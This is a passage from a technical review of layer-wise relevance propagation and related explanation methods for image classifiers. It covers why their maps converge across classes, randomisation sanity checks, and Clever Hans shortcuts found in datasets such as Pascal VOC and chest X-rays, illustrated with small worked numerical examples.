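| Grad-CAM | 66.5 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 41.7 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | 54.5 | 55.1 | 73.1 | 32.6 |
| CLRP | 53.3 | 54.6 | 72.8 | 37.9 |
| LRP-αβ | 29.6 | 47.5 | 70.8 | 37.0 |

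RAP came second on ImageNet. On Pascal VOC, its mAP was lower than that of LRP and Grad-CAM, as expected of a class-agnostic method on photographs with several objects. CLRP and softmax-gradient LRP do respond to the class, but their mAP on VOC was even lower because their maps keep mainly edges, which cover little of an object.

Another experiment hints that RAP's maps depend at least slightly on what happens near the output. Gur and colleagues explained networks that had learned without labels by sorting images into groups the networks formed themselves. They first subtracted the features of the most similar other image, to emphasise what was distinctive, and then explained the group with the highest score. The subtraction raised RAP's removal score from 34.5 to 37.2 on a network trained with SeLa and from 34.8 to 37.4 on one trained with SCAN. AGF reached 37.8 and 38.1. However, the subtraction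 can change which group the test explains, so part of the gain may come from an easier target rather than a different map.

### Why the maps become alike

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a mathematical reason why relevance maps can look the same for different classes. Under the z+ rule, every neuron passes positive shares of its relevance to the neurons below. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second sends 50% to each. If one class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and another with all of it on the second, their relevance is split 70/30 and 50/50 after one layer, and 64/36 and 60/40 after two. The difference between the classes keeps shrinking with each further layer.

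| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 70%, 30% | 50%, 50% |
| 2 | 64%, 36% | 60%, 40% |
| 3 | 62.8%, 37.2% | 62.0%, 38.0% |
| 4 | 62.56%, 37.44% | 62.40%, 37.60% |

The two classes start as differently as possible, but each layer reduces the difference between them to a fifth, so both approach the same split of 62.5% and 37.5%. That split depends on the percentages in the lower layers, and the choice of class soon stops affecting the result.

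For a real network, one can write each layer's percentages as a matrix Z with no negative entries. The whole backward pass is then a product:

C = Z₁ Z₂ … Z_n

Sixt and colleagues prove that such a product approaches a rank-one matrix, C = cγᵀ. Multiplying C by any starting relevance v gives c · (γᵀv), the same map c times a single number. Software rescales heatmaps before displaying them, so this number can at most flip the colours. The product approaches rank one because each multiplication replaces its columns with positively weighted mixtures of the previous columns. These mixtures lie between the vectors they combine, so the columns keep moving closer together.

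The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of matrices that converges to a limit. It excludes limits with a zero column or two orthogonal columns. When the shares are positive, orthogonal columns mean that two neurons have no inputs in common. Convolutional layers come closer to this exception than fully connected layers because distant neurons have separate inputs. Relevance therefore mixes quickly among the filters at one position and more slowly across the image.

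In a simulation with random non-negative matrices of about the sizes in VGG-16, which has 16 layers, the columns of the product became identical to within the computer's precision after seven multiplications. To test whether the same happens in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues placed random relevance vectors at a high layer, passed them down, and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. They used 200 images with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network.

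| LRP setting | Result |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 in every layer | No convergence |
| LRP-α1β0 | Fast convergence, with a median above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network |
| LRP-α2β1 | Convergence to at least 0.99 |
| LRP-α5β4 | Weaker convergence on VGG-16 and considerable convergence on ResNet-50, with noisy maps |
| LRP-0 in fully connected layers, LRP-αβ in convolutional layers | Convergence begins at the convolutional layers |

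LRP-0 avoids this convergence because it equals gradient × input in these networks, and its shares can be negative. LRP-α2β1 also produces negative shares, so the theorem does not cover it, but the measurements show that a moderate amount of negative relevance does not prevent convergence. DeepLIFT, which explains the difference between an image's score and that of a reference image, also passed. It lets positive and negative relevance flow into each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too.

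They then compared each image's map for the true class with its map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps. The methods that converged scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

The two-neuron example also shows what contrastive LRP does. After four layers, the classes differ by 0.16 percentage points. Subtraction leaves only this difference, and rescaling makes it visible. The difference is real information about the class, so the method can distinguish zebras from elephants. But each further layer shrinks it, so Sixt and colleagues are right that subtraction doesn't fix the underlying problem.

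Composites delay the convergence. On VGG-16, the class-specific relevance from the fully connected layers can brighten or dim whole regions, but the convolutional layers then determine the detail within each region. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, Sixt and colleagues found that a composite did not prevent convergence across the image. This is hard to reconcile with the grid test by Rao and colleagues, in which a composite separated four photographs well on ResNet-152. Photographs in a grid are farther apart than two animals in one picture, so their relevance may mix less.

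Class-agnostic maps can still be useful in some applications. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local features may predict the disease and the image contains no competing object. A map of the features salient to the network may be enough there. It would not explain why the network predicted one disease rather than another when both leave traces in the same scan.

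### Whether RAP's shift prevents convergence

Sixt and colleagues did not test RAP, so its behavior has to be worked out from its formulas. The last layer already brings the classes close together. Suppose one neuron detects cat fur and another detects a dog's muzzle. They contribute 4 and −3 to the "cat" logit and −3 and 4 to the "dog" logit, so both logits are 1.

| Method | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" | Cosine similarity |
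|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4, −3 | −3, 4 | −0.96 |
| z+ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| RAP | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.57 | 0.96 |

LRP-0 starts the two classes in nearly opposite directions. Under RAP, which takes absolute values at this layer, they start out nearly the same.

In the hidden layers, RAP's equal shift makes some shares negative, so the theorem no longer applies directly. The shift can also slow the convergence a little. Suppose four active neurons hold shares of 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 for one class and 0.45, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20 for another. Subtracting 0.10 from every share keeps the differences between the classes the same but reduces the part they have in common, so their cosine similarity falls from 0.995 to 0.992.

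The shift cannot restore information that has already been lost. For a given image, the division and the shift are both linear in the incoming relevance, so if the relevance for two classes is proportional when it enters a layer, it is still proportional when it leaves. AGF uses the same kind of shift and does respond to the class, so the shift does not make RAP class-agnostic. The more likely causes are the absolute values at the last layer and the positive shares below it. Repeating the cosine measurement for RAP would be easy and would show how much each of them matters.

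### Replacing trained weights with random ones

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the randomisation check in 2018, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised a network's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and measured how much the saliency maps changed. Guided Backprop failed because its maps stayed nearly the same even though the network's output had changed completely.

Sixt and colleagues repeated the check on VGG-16 with more methods. Randomising the last layer sometimes only flipped a map's sign, so they measured similarity with the map both as it was and inverted, and kept the higher value. The methods that converge, including LRP-α1β0 and LRP-α2β1, still produced similar maps after some convolutional layers were randomised. Maps from LRP-0 and the other gradient methods changed much more. Maps from a composite also changed, mainly in how strongly they coloured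 each region.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, most of whom had helped to invent LRP, objected to ranking methods by the randomisation check. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, they found that Guided Backprop and several LRP variants did worse than the gradient methods under randomisation, but substantially better in a test that replaced the most relevant regions with blurred copies. They give two reasons why randomisation can mislead.

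Noise can lower the SSIM between two maps, because SSIM depends on the covariance between their matching patches. If both patches have the same average and a variance of 1, SSIM equals the covariance, ignoring small constants. Two smooth maps with a covariance of 0.8 then score 0.8, while two maps of unrelated noise score 0, which counts as an excellent result. The erratic derivatives of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient methods gain an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the prediction.

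The second reason is that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. If the unchanged lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the patch should remain irrelevant. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper part of VGG-16 and found that LRP still highlighted faces, the outline of a fish and a golf ball, while water and grass stayed blank. In ResNet-34, randomising one convolutional layer near the output left the logits strongly correlated with the original ones, because a skip connection carried most of the signal past that layer. The part of the LRP map that passed through the skip connection correctly stayed almost the same.

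Binder and colleagues prove that if two equally large groups of neurons feed into a neuron through random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as high as any in the other, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution. Regions with high activations therefore usually dominate the output both before and after the weights are randomised.

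These are good reasons to follow Binder and colleagues' recommendation to treat randomisation as a test that a method passes or fails, and not to rank methods by their similarity scores. They do not defend the z+ rule, though, because its maps are still nearly identical when a user asks for another class, which changes no weights and does not require a skip connection to carry an old signal. Binder and colleagues' VGG-16 maps also come from a composite with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, and this composite is less vulnerable to convergence than the z+ rule alone.

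### Limits on relevance that ignore the weights

A later defence concerns the size of relevance scores. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, prove limits for LRP-αβ, which they call LRP-β. If the starting relevance is 1, then t layers further down the positive relevance cannot sum to more than

2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t

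and the negative relevance cannot sum to less than

−2^(t−1) · β · (1 + β)^(t−1)

The table gives these limits for LRP-α2β1 (β = 1) over up to three layers. The last column follows a single step of their proof exactly, in which positive relevance can grow to at most twice its size plus the size of the negative relevance, and the reverse holds for negative relevance.

| Layers | Published limits | Limits from repeating the step |
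|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 |
| 2 | 8 and −4 | 5 and −4 |
| 3 | 32 and −16 | 14 and −13 |

The published limits are correct but loose, allowing a range of about three billion for the 16 weight layers of VGG-16. They are interesting because they do not depend on the size of the weights. In a three-layer network without biases, doubling all the weights multiplies the gradient by eight but leaves the shares under LRP-αβ unchanged.

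This makes averages of LRP maps over altered copies of an image vary less than averages of gradient maps. On ResNet-50, with 100 noisy copies per average and all averages rescaled to the same length, two averages of gradient maps differed 3.1 times as much as two averages of LRP-α1β0 maps, but only 1.3 times as much as two averages of LRP-α2β1 maps.

The convergence argument explains why LRP maps stay alike when the weights are randomized. The paper presents the limits as the explanation, but they explain only why the maps' values do not grow without bound. They restrict the amount of relevance, not where it goes. With β = 0, a map that puts all the relevance on the cat and a map that puts it all on the dog both respect the limits.

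Raising β strengthens negative relevance, which keeps the classes apart but also adds noise that hides the important regions. LRP-α5β4 converged less on VGG-16, and so preserved more class information. But in the supplement to the 2026 conference version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, removing the most relevant regions lowered the score less when β was too high, on two convolutional networks and a transformer.

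### Maps of the information a network uses

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that a map from Guided Backprop or the z+ rule shows which information from the image the network used, and that people misread its values as scores for individual pixels. Their argument relies on the fact that these methods discard negative terms during the backward pass.

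A drawing with two input values shows the effect. Eight weight vectors of length 1 are spread evenly around a circle, and the input points midway between two of them. The ReLU switches off the four neurons whose weights point away from the input. The weight vectors of the other four lie 22.5 and 67.5 degrees to either side of the input. If all four neurons pass back a relevance of 1, the sum of their weight vectors points exactly along the input. If two of them, one on each side and at different angles from the input, pass back −1, the sum can point at a right angle to the input. Discarding those two brings the sum back to within 22.5 degrees of the input.

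Zheng and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, enough neurons, and random weights with no preferred direction, the resulting map is approximately the input itself. This explains why a map can look sensible even when random weights have ruined the classifier. A second theorem gives conditions under which good alignment in one layer improves alignment in the next. In a trained VGG-16, the alignment was weaker. The maps kept the edges of a bird but lost the leaves and branches in the background, so training affects which parts of the image appear in the map.

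Zheng and colleagues tested this account against the two earlier ones. To challenge Sixt and colleagues, they set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The maps then lost much of their content, although on Zheng and colleagues' reading of the convergence argument, no change in the upper layers should matter. But in matrices with so few nonzero entries, many columns share no inputs, which is close to the case the theorem excludes. The experiment shows that convergence needs dense connections, but it does not refute the convergence argument.

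In a more informative test, they examined the role of large activations by passing relevance back from only the strongest 10% of activations in a layer, and then from only the weakest 10% of those above zero. The two maps differed when relevance started in the lower layers but were the same when it started in the upper layers. High activations therefore cannot be the main reason that maps change little when the upper layers are randomised.

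If Zheng and colleagues are right, a z+ map is a filtered copy of the image. Such a map could help show what the network has discarded, but it would not be a decomposition of one class's logit, even though its values sum to that logit. Their theory covers only rules that discard negative terms, so it does not apply to LRP-0 or to the fully connected layers of a composite, where most of the information about the class enters the map.

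## Faults found in working classifiers

A classifier can score well on a test set for the wrong reason. If every boat in the photographs is afloat, for example, a classifier can find boats by recognising water. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Most of the evidence that relevance maps help people notice such faults comes from individual cases in which somebody saw from a map that the classifier was using a cue it should not have used.

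### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known case is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on the photographs of Pascal VOC 2007. One was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older method that does not use a neural network. It describes small patches of an image by the directions of their edges, summarises these descriptions for the whole image and for seven parts of it, and scores the summary with a linear classifier. The two recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher-vector classifier.

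LRP can be applied to both the convolutional network and the Fisher-vector classifier because it only requires a computation made of successive steps. For a horse photograph, LRP assigned the network's relevance to the horse and its rider, but assigned the Fisher-vector classifier's relevance mostly to a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag because they came from the same online archive. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

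Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited images to check what the map suggested. When they removed the tag, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and the relevance in that corner disappeared while the rest of the map stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, its output changed to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the convolutional network, so only the Fisher-vector classifier had this fault. They attribute the difference partly to the way the Fisher-vector classifier summarises parts of the image separately, which makes a cue in a fixed place easy to learn, and partly to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, which is larger and more varied.

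The edits are stronger evidence than the map because they show that the classifier relied on the tag, even if LRP divided the relevance badly elsewhere in the image. LRP was useful for choosing which few pixels to edit.

In the same photographs, the relevance maps suggest that only the Fisher-vector classifier relied on show-jumping hurdles. Its maps had relevance on the hurdles, while the network's had relevance on the horses, photographed from the front in mid-jump, and on the riders' knees. Both classifiers found a larger share of the horses in pictures with hurdles, so detection rates alone would suggest that both relied on the hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues report no edits that removed the hurdles, so this reading is less certain than the one about the tag.

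### Sorting many maps at once

Finding a tag this way depends on somebody looking at the right map. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of images. It has four steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class and shrink it, for example to 20 by 20 values.
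2. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
3. Use the links to estimate how many separate groups the maps form.
4. Inspect the groups.

The third step uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which in its simplest form is L = D − W, where W holds the strength of the link between each pair of maps and D holds each map's total on the diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if four maps form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. A weak link of 0.1 between the pairs changes them to 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. There are still two small values followed by a jump, which indicates two nearly separate groups.

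For the Fisher-vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of relevance maps for the horse class. One group had relevance on horses and riders, and another had it on hurdles and similar scenery. The other two had it on the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the convolutional network. In one group of aeroplane maps, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the image. The network needed square inputs, so preprocessing had filled the missing strips with repeated border pixels. Photographs of aeroplanes often have plain sky there, and the network had learned to treat smooth, uniform strips as evidence for "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues tried five other ways to make the images square. All five lowered the average aeroplane score, and strips of random noise lowered it most. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes,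 so this fault was milder than the one with the tag.

### Chest X-rays

Neither of these experiments included RAP. In *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks in Medical Diagnosis*, Nam and Lee (2021), who had both helped to develop RAP, used it and LRP-α1β0 to explain the predictions of CheXNet, a convolutional network trained to recognise 14 conditions in chest X-rays. They used 984 X-rays with boxes around the affected areas. They compared both methods with class activation mapping (CAM), which adds up the last convolutional layer's feature maps, weighted by their importance for the class, and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

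They scaled each map to a maximum of 1, removed everything below a threshold, and measured the mean intersection over union with the boxes. The table shows three of the eight conditions that had boxes.

| Condition | Threshold | CAM | LRP-α1β0 | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.1 | 0.336 | 0.687 | 0.754 |
| | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.428 | 0.622 |
| | 0.5 | 0.635 | 0.424 | 0.480 |
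| Pneumonia | 0.1 | 0.295 | 0.568 | 0.572 |
| | 0.3 | 0.403 | 0.564 | 0.608 |
| | 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.482 | 0.525 |
| Nodule | 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.435 | 0.416 |
| | 0.3 | 0.286 | 0.545 | 0.496 |
| | 0.5 | 0.369 | 0.551 | 0.527 |

Whether RAP or LRP scores higher depends largely on the threshold. RAP scored higher for three of the eight conditions at a threshold of 0.1 and for six at 0.5. With each method at its best threshold, each scored higher for four. RAP's clearest advantage was for the heart, which is large, while LRP did better for nodules, which are small. This fits RAP's tendency to cover whole objects. CAM's scores were still rising at 0.5, the highest threshold in the study, so the comparison may understate its best performance.

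Overlap with a box does not show what a network used, but Nam and Lee also found a possible fault. They trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 to distinguish X-rays with pneumonia from normal ones. The networks reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.842 to 0.858, compared with 0.827 for CheXNet on the same task. AUC is the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random normal one, so guessing would give 0.5.

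For an X-ray that the three networks correctly classified as pneumonia, their relevance lay away from the lesions and had no regular pattern, while CheXNet's lay on the lesions. For a normal X-ray, the three networks' relevance lay on the clear shape of the lungs. Nam and Lee conclude that these networks had learned what healthy lungs look like instead of what pneumonia looks like.

They did not test this by changing the images, and the maps could also mean that a lesion matters because it hides the signs of a healthy lung. Neither method can properly show such evidence against "normal", because LRP-α1β0 ignores negative contributions and negative relevance in RAP means low influence. Replacing the lesion with healthy tissue and measuring both scores would help show which explanation is right.

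### Tissue samples

Innani, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 studies of tissue images in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. They point out that LRP and similar methods identify regions associated with a prediction, but that showing a region influences the output requires changing that region. They recommend such tests in general.

In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) tested a suspected fault by training a GoogLeNet on 2,116 images of breast tissue, each labelled "cancer" or "healthy" according to the central cell alone. The LRP maps showed most of the relevance near the centre, and the network sometimes missed cancer elsewhere. The test images could not reveal this because they were labelled the same way.

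Hägele and colleagues trained another network on random crops, so that the labelled cell was no longer always in the middle. The relevance spread more evenly, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) rose by 5%. This AUC measures how well positive relevance picks out cancer cells that a pathologist had marked, so the increase means that the relevance maps improved and is only indirect evidence that the network classified tissue better.

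In another experiment, the researchers deliberately introduced a fault by adding a square of 5 by 5 pixels, in a colour close to that of the stained tissue, to the corner of every cancer image. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images with the same square, and the relevance in its LRP maps was on the square. The square covered 0.06% of the image and was sometimes hardly visible. This shows that LRP can reveal a very small cue, although the researchers knew where to look.

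### Searching for known faults

The published cases do not show how often such a search succeeds. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, provide better evidence because they knew the misleading cue in advance. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five datasets, four of them in two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue agreed with the class in 98% of the images. In the asymmetric version, 98% of one class had the same value of the cue, while the other class was evenly split. Each version had 1,000 images for training and validation, so the rarest combinations of class and cue had only 10. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, was larger and kept its natural imbalance.

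The networks learned to use the cues. On the symmetric Squares dataset, for example, accuracy was 97.5% on validation images with the same imbalance but only 51.1% on balanced test images.

Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to label each image by its cue. They made the maps with concept relevance propagation, a variant of LRP that can restrict relevance to chosen filters. The class and the cue together divide each dataset into four groups. The table shows the percentage of correct labels in the group where SpRAy did worst.

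| Dataset | Class to recognise | Misleading cue | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 81.8% | 98.4% |
| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of a watermark | 20.0% | Unusable |
| CelebA Blond | Blond hair | Gender | Unusable | Unusable |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in tissue | Colour typical of a hospital | Unusable | 64.5% |
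| Follicles (one version) | Stage of growth | Size | 63.4% | – |

SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine versions, and only those for Squares were nearly perfect. The 20% for CelebA Smiling is low because only 6 of the 30 images that SpRAy put in one group belonged there. That group really had 10 images. According to the study's text, the symmetric version of this dataset is the one where SpRAy failed, but the tables have results for that version and none for the asymmetric one.

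Even these labels required a lot of manual work. Four standard clustering algorithms almost never found usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps as points and drew the groups by hand. They also had to try different layers of the network, and maps that looked clear to a person did not always give good groups. They doubt that anyone who did not already know the cue could have repeated their results.

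SpRAy sometimes grouped the images by other features. In Camelyon17, it picked out a few images with a black bar across them, and in CelebA Blond it sorted faces by background colour. Both may be further cues that the networks had learned by chance, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to test this.

Noticing that something is wrong is easier than sorting every image correctly. In the smile classifier, for example, SpRAy's labels for the watermark were poor, but the watermark is clearly visible in individual LRP maps. Cues without a fixed place are harder to notice. A hospital's typical colour, for example, covers the whole image, and an LRP map shows where the relevance lies but not whether colour or shape caused it.

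Some repairs also depend on accurate labels. RR-ClArC, one method in the study, trains a network further with a penalty for relying on the cue. On Follicles, it raised average accuracy across the four groups from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from SpRAy. The most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, does not need these labels. It alters images until the network's prediction changes, has a teacher check whether the class has really changed, and trains the network on the cases where it has not. It came first on six of the nine versions. Bender helped to develop this method. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, and a user would have to replace that network with a human expert.

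These conditions were harder than in the horse photographs, where the tag was either present or absent and appeared on a fifth of the images. SpRAy may therefore work better when a cue is common and distinct. But researchers usually publish a case because a map led them to a fault, so the published cases leave out faults that nobody noticed. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through the network's maps for all 20 classes before running SpRAy, and had missed the strips around the aeroplanes.

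## Why a relevance map is not a gradient of the training loss

The statement that LRP and RAP are "non-differentiable with respect to the training objective" can mean three things. It is true if it means that a relevance map is not a derivative of the loss. If it means that the map itself can't be differentiated, it is wrong, because the map is differentiable except at certain points. It can also mean that ordinary software computes the map in a way that stops the gradients of a loss from passing through it, which is true of much existing code but is not a property of the methods. Taken literally, the phrase reverses the order of differentiation, since training differentiates the objective with respect to the weights.

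Several papers make similar but narrower claims. Nielsen and colleagues call methods like LRP an alternative to calculating gradients. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that LRP "does not rely on gradients". Nam and Lee describe LRP and RAP as a backward pass after the network is fully trained. These claims don't imply that the maps have no derivatives, and Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli write in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) that the LRP rules are differentiable.

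### Loss gradients and relevance

Suppose the four-neuron example is a complete classifier with two classes, and its output of 1 is the logit for class 1. This logit gives class 1 a probability P of 0.73. With logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight of neuron i is

∂L/∂w_i = (P − y) · a_i

where y is the label, 1 or 0. For the first weight and label 1, it is (0.73 − 1) × 2 = −0.54, so gradient descent would raise the weight. The z+ relevance of the first neuron is 0.67. The table compares the two kinds of quantity for all four neurons, using RAP's last-layer rule because the example is now the output.

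| Quantity | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient for the weight, label 1 | −0.54 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Loss gradient for the weight, label 0 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| LRP-0 relevance | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| z+ relevance | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| RAP relevance | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |

Changing the label reverses the sign of every loss gradient but leaves the relevance unchanged, because neither LRP nor RAP uses the label. Neuron 4 has no relevance, yet training would still change its weight, since the neuron is active and a positive weight would raise the logit. As the network becomes more confident in the correct label, the loss gradient shrinks while the relevance grows. If all the activations were five times as large, the logit would be 5, the loss gradient for the first weight would shrink to −0.07, and the z+ relevance of neuron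 1 would grow to 3.33.

The backward passes of LRP and backpropagation also multiply by different numbers. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP-ε, with ε small enough to ignore, follows the chain rule but replaces the slope of the activation function at the neuron's total input with the activation divided by that total. Both numbers are 1 for an active ReLU, but for tanh with a total input of 2, the slope is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.48. Binder and colleagues extend the comparison to other rules by writing LRP as a product of matrices, like the chain rule, with each partial derivative replaced by the share that the rule assigns.

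For the z+ rule, the ratio is the fraction of a neuron's positive input that remains after negative input cancels the rest. Neuron 1's relevance is its activation times its weight times this ratio, or 2 × 1 × 1/3 = 0.67. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* points out that this ratio varies with the image even while no ReLU switches, whereas the gradient of a ReLU network stays constant until one does.

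The z+ map is not the gradient of any other loss either. If the four relevances were the derivatives of some function of the activations, the effect of activation 3 on the relevance of neuron 1 would have to equal the effect of activation 1 on the relevance of neuron 3. But the first effect is −4/3, because more inhibition leaves less relevance to divide, and the second is zero, because the z+ rule always assigns neuron 3 zero relevance. The same check shows that the relevances are not derivatives with respect to the weights.

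LRP-0 is the exception among the rules because its map in a ReLU network is the logit's gradient multiplied by the input. Gibaru and Nyiri show an even closer connection with training, since the same backward pass gives the logit's derivative with respect to each neuron and each weight. In the example, the weight derivatives are 2, 1, 1 and 1, and multiplying them by the respective weights 1, 1, −2 and 0 gives the LRP-0 relevance that flows through each connection.

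Even so, the LRP-0 map is a product with the gradient of one logit, and the loss depends on all of them. For cross-entropy, the chain rule gives

x_i · ∂L/∂x_i = Σ_c (P_c − y_c) · R_i(c)

where R_i(c) is the LRP-0 relevance of pixel i for class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If three classes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first is correct, one would have to add their LRP-0 maps with weights of −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 to obtain the loss gradient times the input.

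### Differentiating the map

A relevance map is a function of the weights, so one can ask how it changes when they change. In the example, with the first two weights as variables, the z+ relevance of neuron 1 is

R_1 = 2w₁ · (2w₁ + w₂ − 2) / (2w₁ + w₂)

The derivative of the neuron's LRP relevance with respect to w₁ is 14/9, or about 1.56, so raising the weight from 1 to 1.01 raises the relevance from 0.667 to 0.682. The derivative of its RAP relevance is 1.04. Gradient descent could use either derivative to reduce the neuron's relevance. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) lists LRP among the differentiable explanations, along with input gradients and gradient × input.

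The derivative of relevance with respect to a weight does not exist everywhere. Under the z+ rule, neuron 4 receives relevance only if its weight is positive. The slope of its relevance changes from 0 to 1/3 as the weight rises through zero, which leaves a kink there. A ReLU has the same kind of kink at zero, and networks full of ReLUs train well, so this is not a particular problem for relevance maps. At the kink, software uses one of the two slopes.

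In theory, only exceptional images put a neuron exactly on a kink. Ties between four zero activations in a VGG-16 max-pooling block are not exceptional, because they persist for every sufficiently similar image. They don't affect the relevance map, though, because the block has no relevance to pass on, whichever activation the software treats as the maximum.

### Jumps

A jump is worse than a kink because the map changes abruptly and the derivatives on either side don't reflect the change. A jump can occur even in a network with one pixel and one hidden neuron. In this example, the pixel has a value of 1 and a weight w to the hidden neuron, and the hidden neuron has a bias of −1 and a weight of 4 to the logit. The table shows the pixel's relevance as w increases, with each rule applied at the hidden neuron.

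| Weight w | Logit | LRP-0 | LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 | z+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1.10 | 0.40 | 4.40 | 1.26 | 0.40 |
| 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 6.40 | 4.00 |

Under LRP-0, the pixel's relevance jumps from 0 to about 4 when the neuron switches on, while the bias receives −4 and the logit barely changes. At w = 0.99, both the relevance and its derivative are zero, so a training procedure that penalised this pixel's relevance would make no correction. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that the size of such a jump depends on the contributions that cancel at the neuron, however small the change that triggers it. In one of their examples, the relevance of two inputs changes from 2 and 2 to 0 and 4 while the output stays at 6.

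The z+ rule is continuous at a ReLU switch, because the neuron has almost no relevance to divide when its activation is close to zero. LRP-ε is also continuous there. Bassi and colleagues show why by rewriting it as gradient × input, except that each ReLU multiplies the backward signal by a / (a + ε) instead of by 1, where a is the ReLU's activation. If ε is 0.25, an activation of 0.01 passes on about 4% of the signal. A smaller ε makes the transition steeper, and at ε = 0 it becomes the jump of LRP-0.

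LRP-α2β1 is usually continuous at a ReLU switch too, but it jumps if the neuron that switches on makes the first negative contribution to a neuron above it. Suppose neuron 3 in the four-neuron example starts inactive. The contributions are then 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the repaired version of the rule, which uses z+ at neurons without negative contributions, assigns these same values as relevances. If the activation of neuron 3 rises to 0.005, the output falls only from 3 to 2.99, but the relevances become 3.99, 1.99, −2.99 and 0. RAP doesn't jump here, because the relevance it assigns to negative contributions shrinks with them.

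With winner-takes-all pooling, the relevance map can jump under any propagation rule when the winner of a block changes. The map stays the same only if the block has no relevance or if both candidates would send it to the same pixels in the same proportions. The proportional pooling rule avoids this jump. Whether LRP avoids discontinuities therefore depends on the propagation rule and on how pooling is handled, so *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* goes too far in saying that LRP avoids them because it does not rely on gradients.

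Gibaru and Nyiri measured the combined effect in VGG-16 by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs. The logit changed by a median of 0.000005, but 176 of the 13.6 million ReLUs switched on or off, and 2,785 pooling blocks selected a different input as the maximum.

| Rule | Median change in the map |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1.5% |
| Activity-weighted | 0.11% |
| LRP-α2β1, repaired | 0.073% |
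| z+ | 0.06% |

The LRP-0 map moved at least 13 times as much as any other. This fits the theory, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the ReLUs from that of pooling. The result also suggests that a change of winner in a pooling block has little effect on the maps from the other three rules, probably because the candidates in a block are neighbours that respond to overlapping parts of the image.

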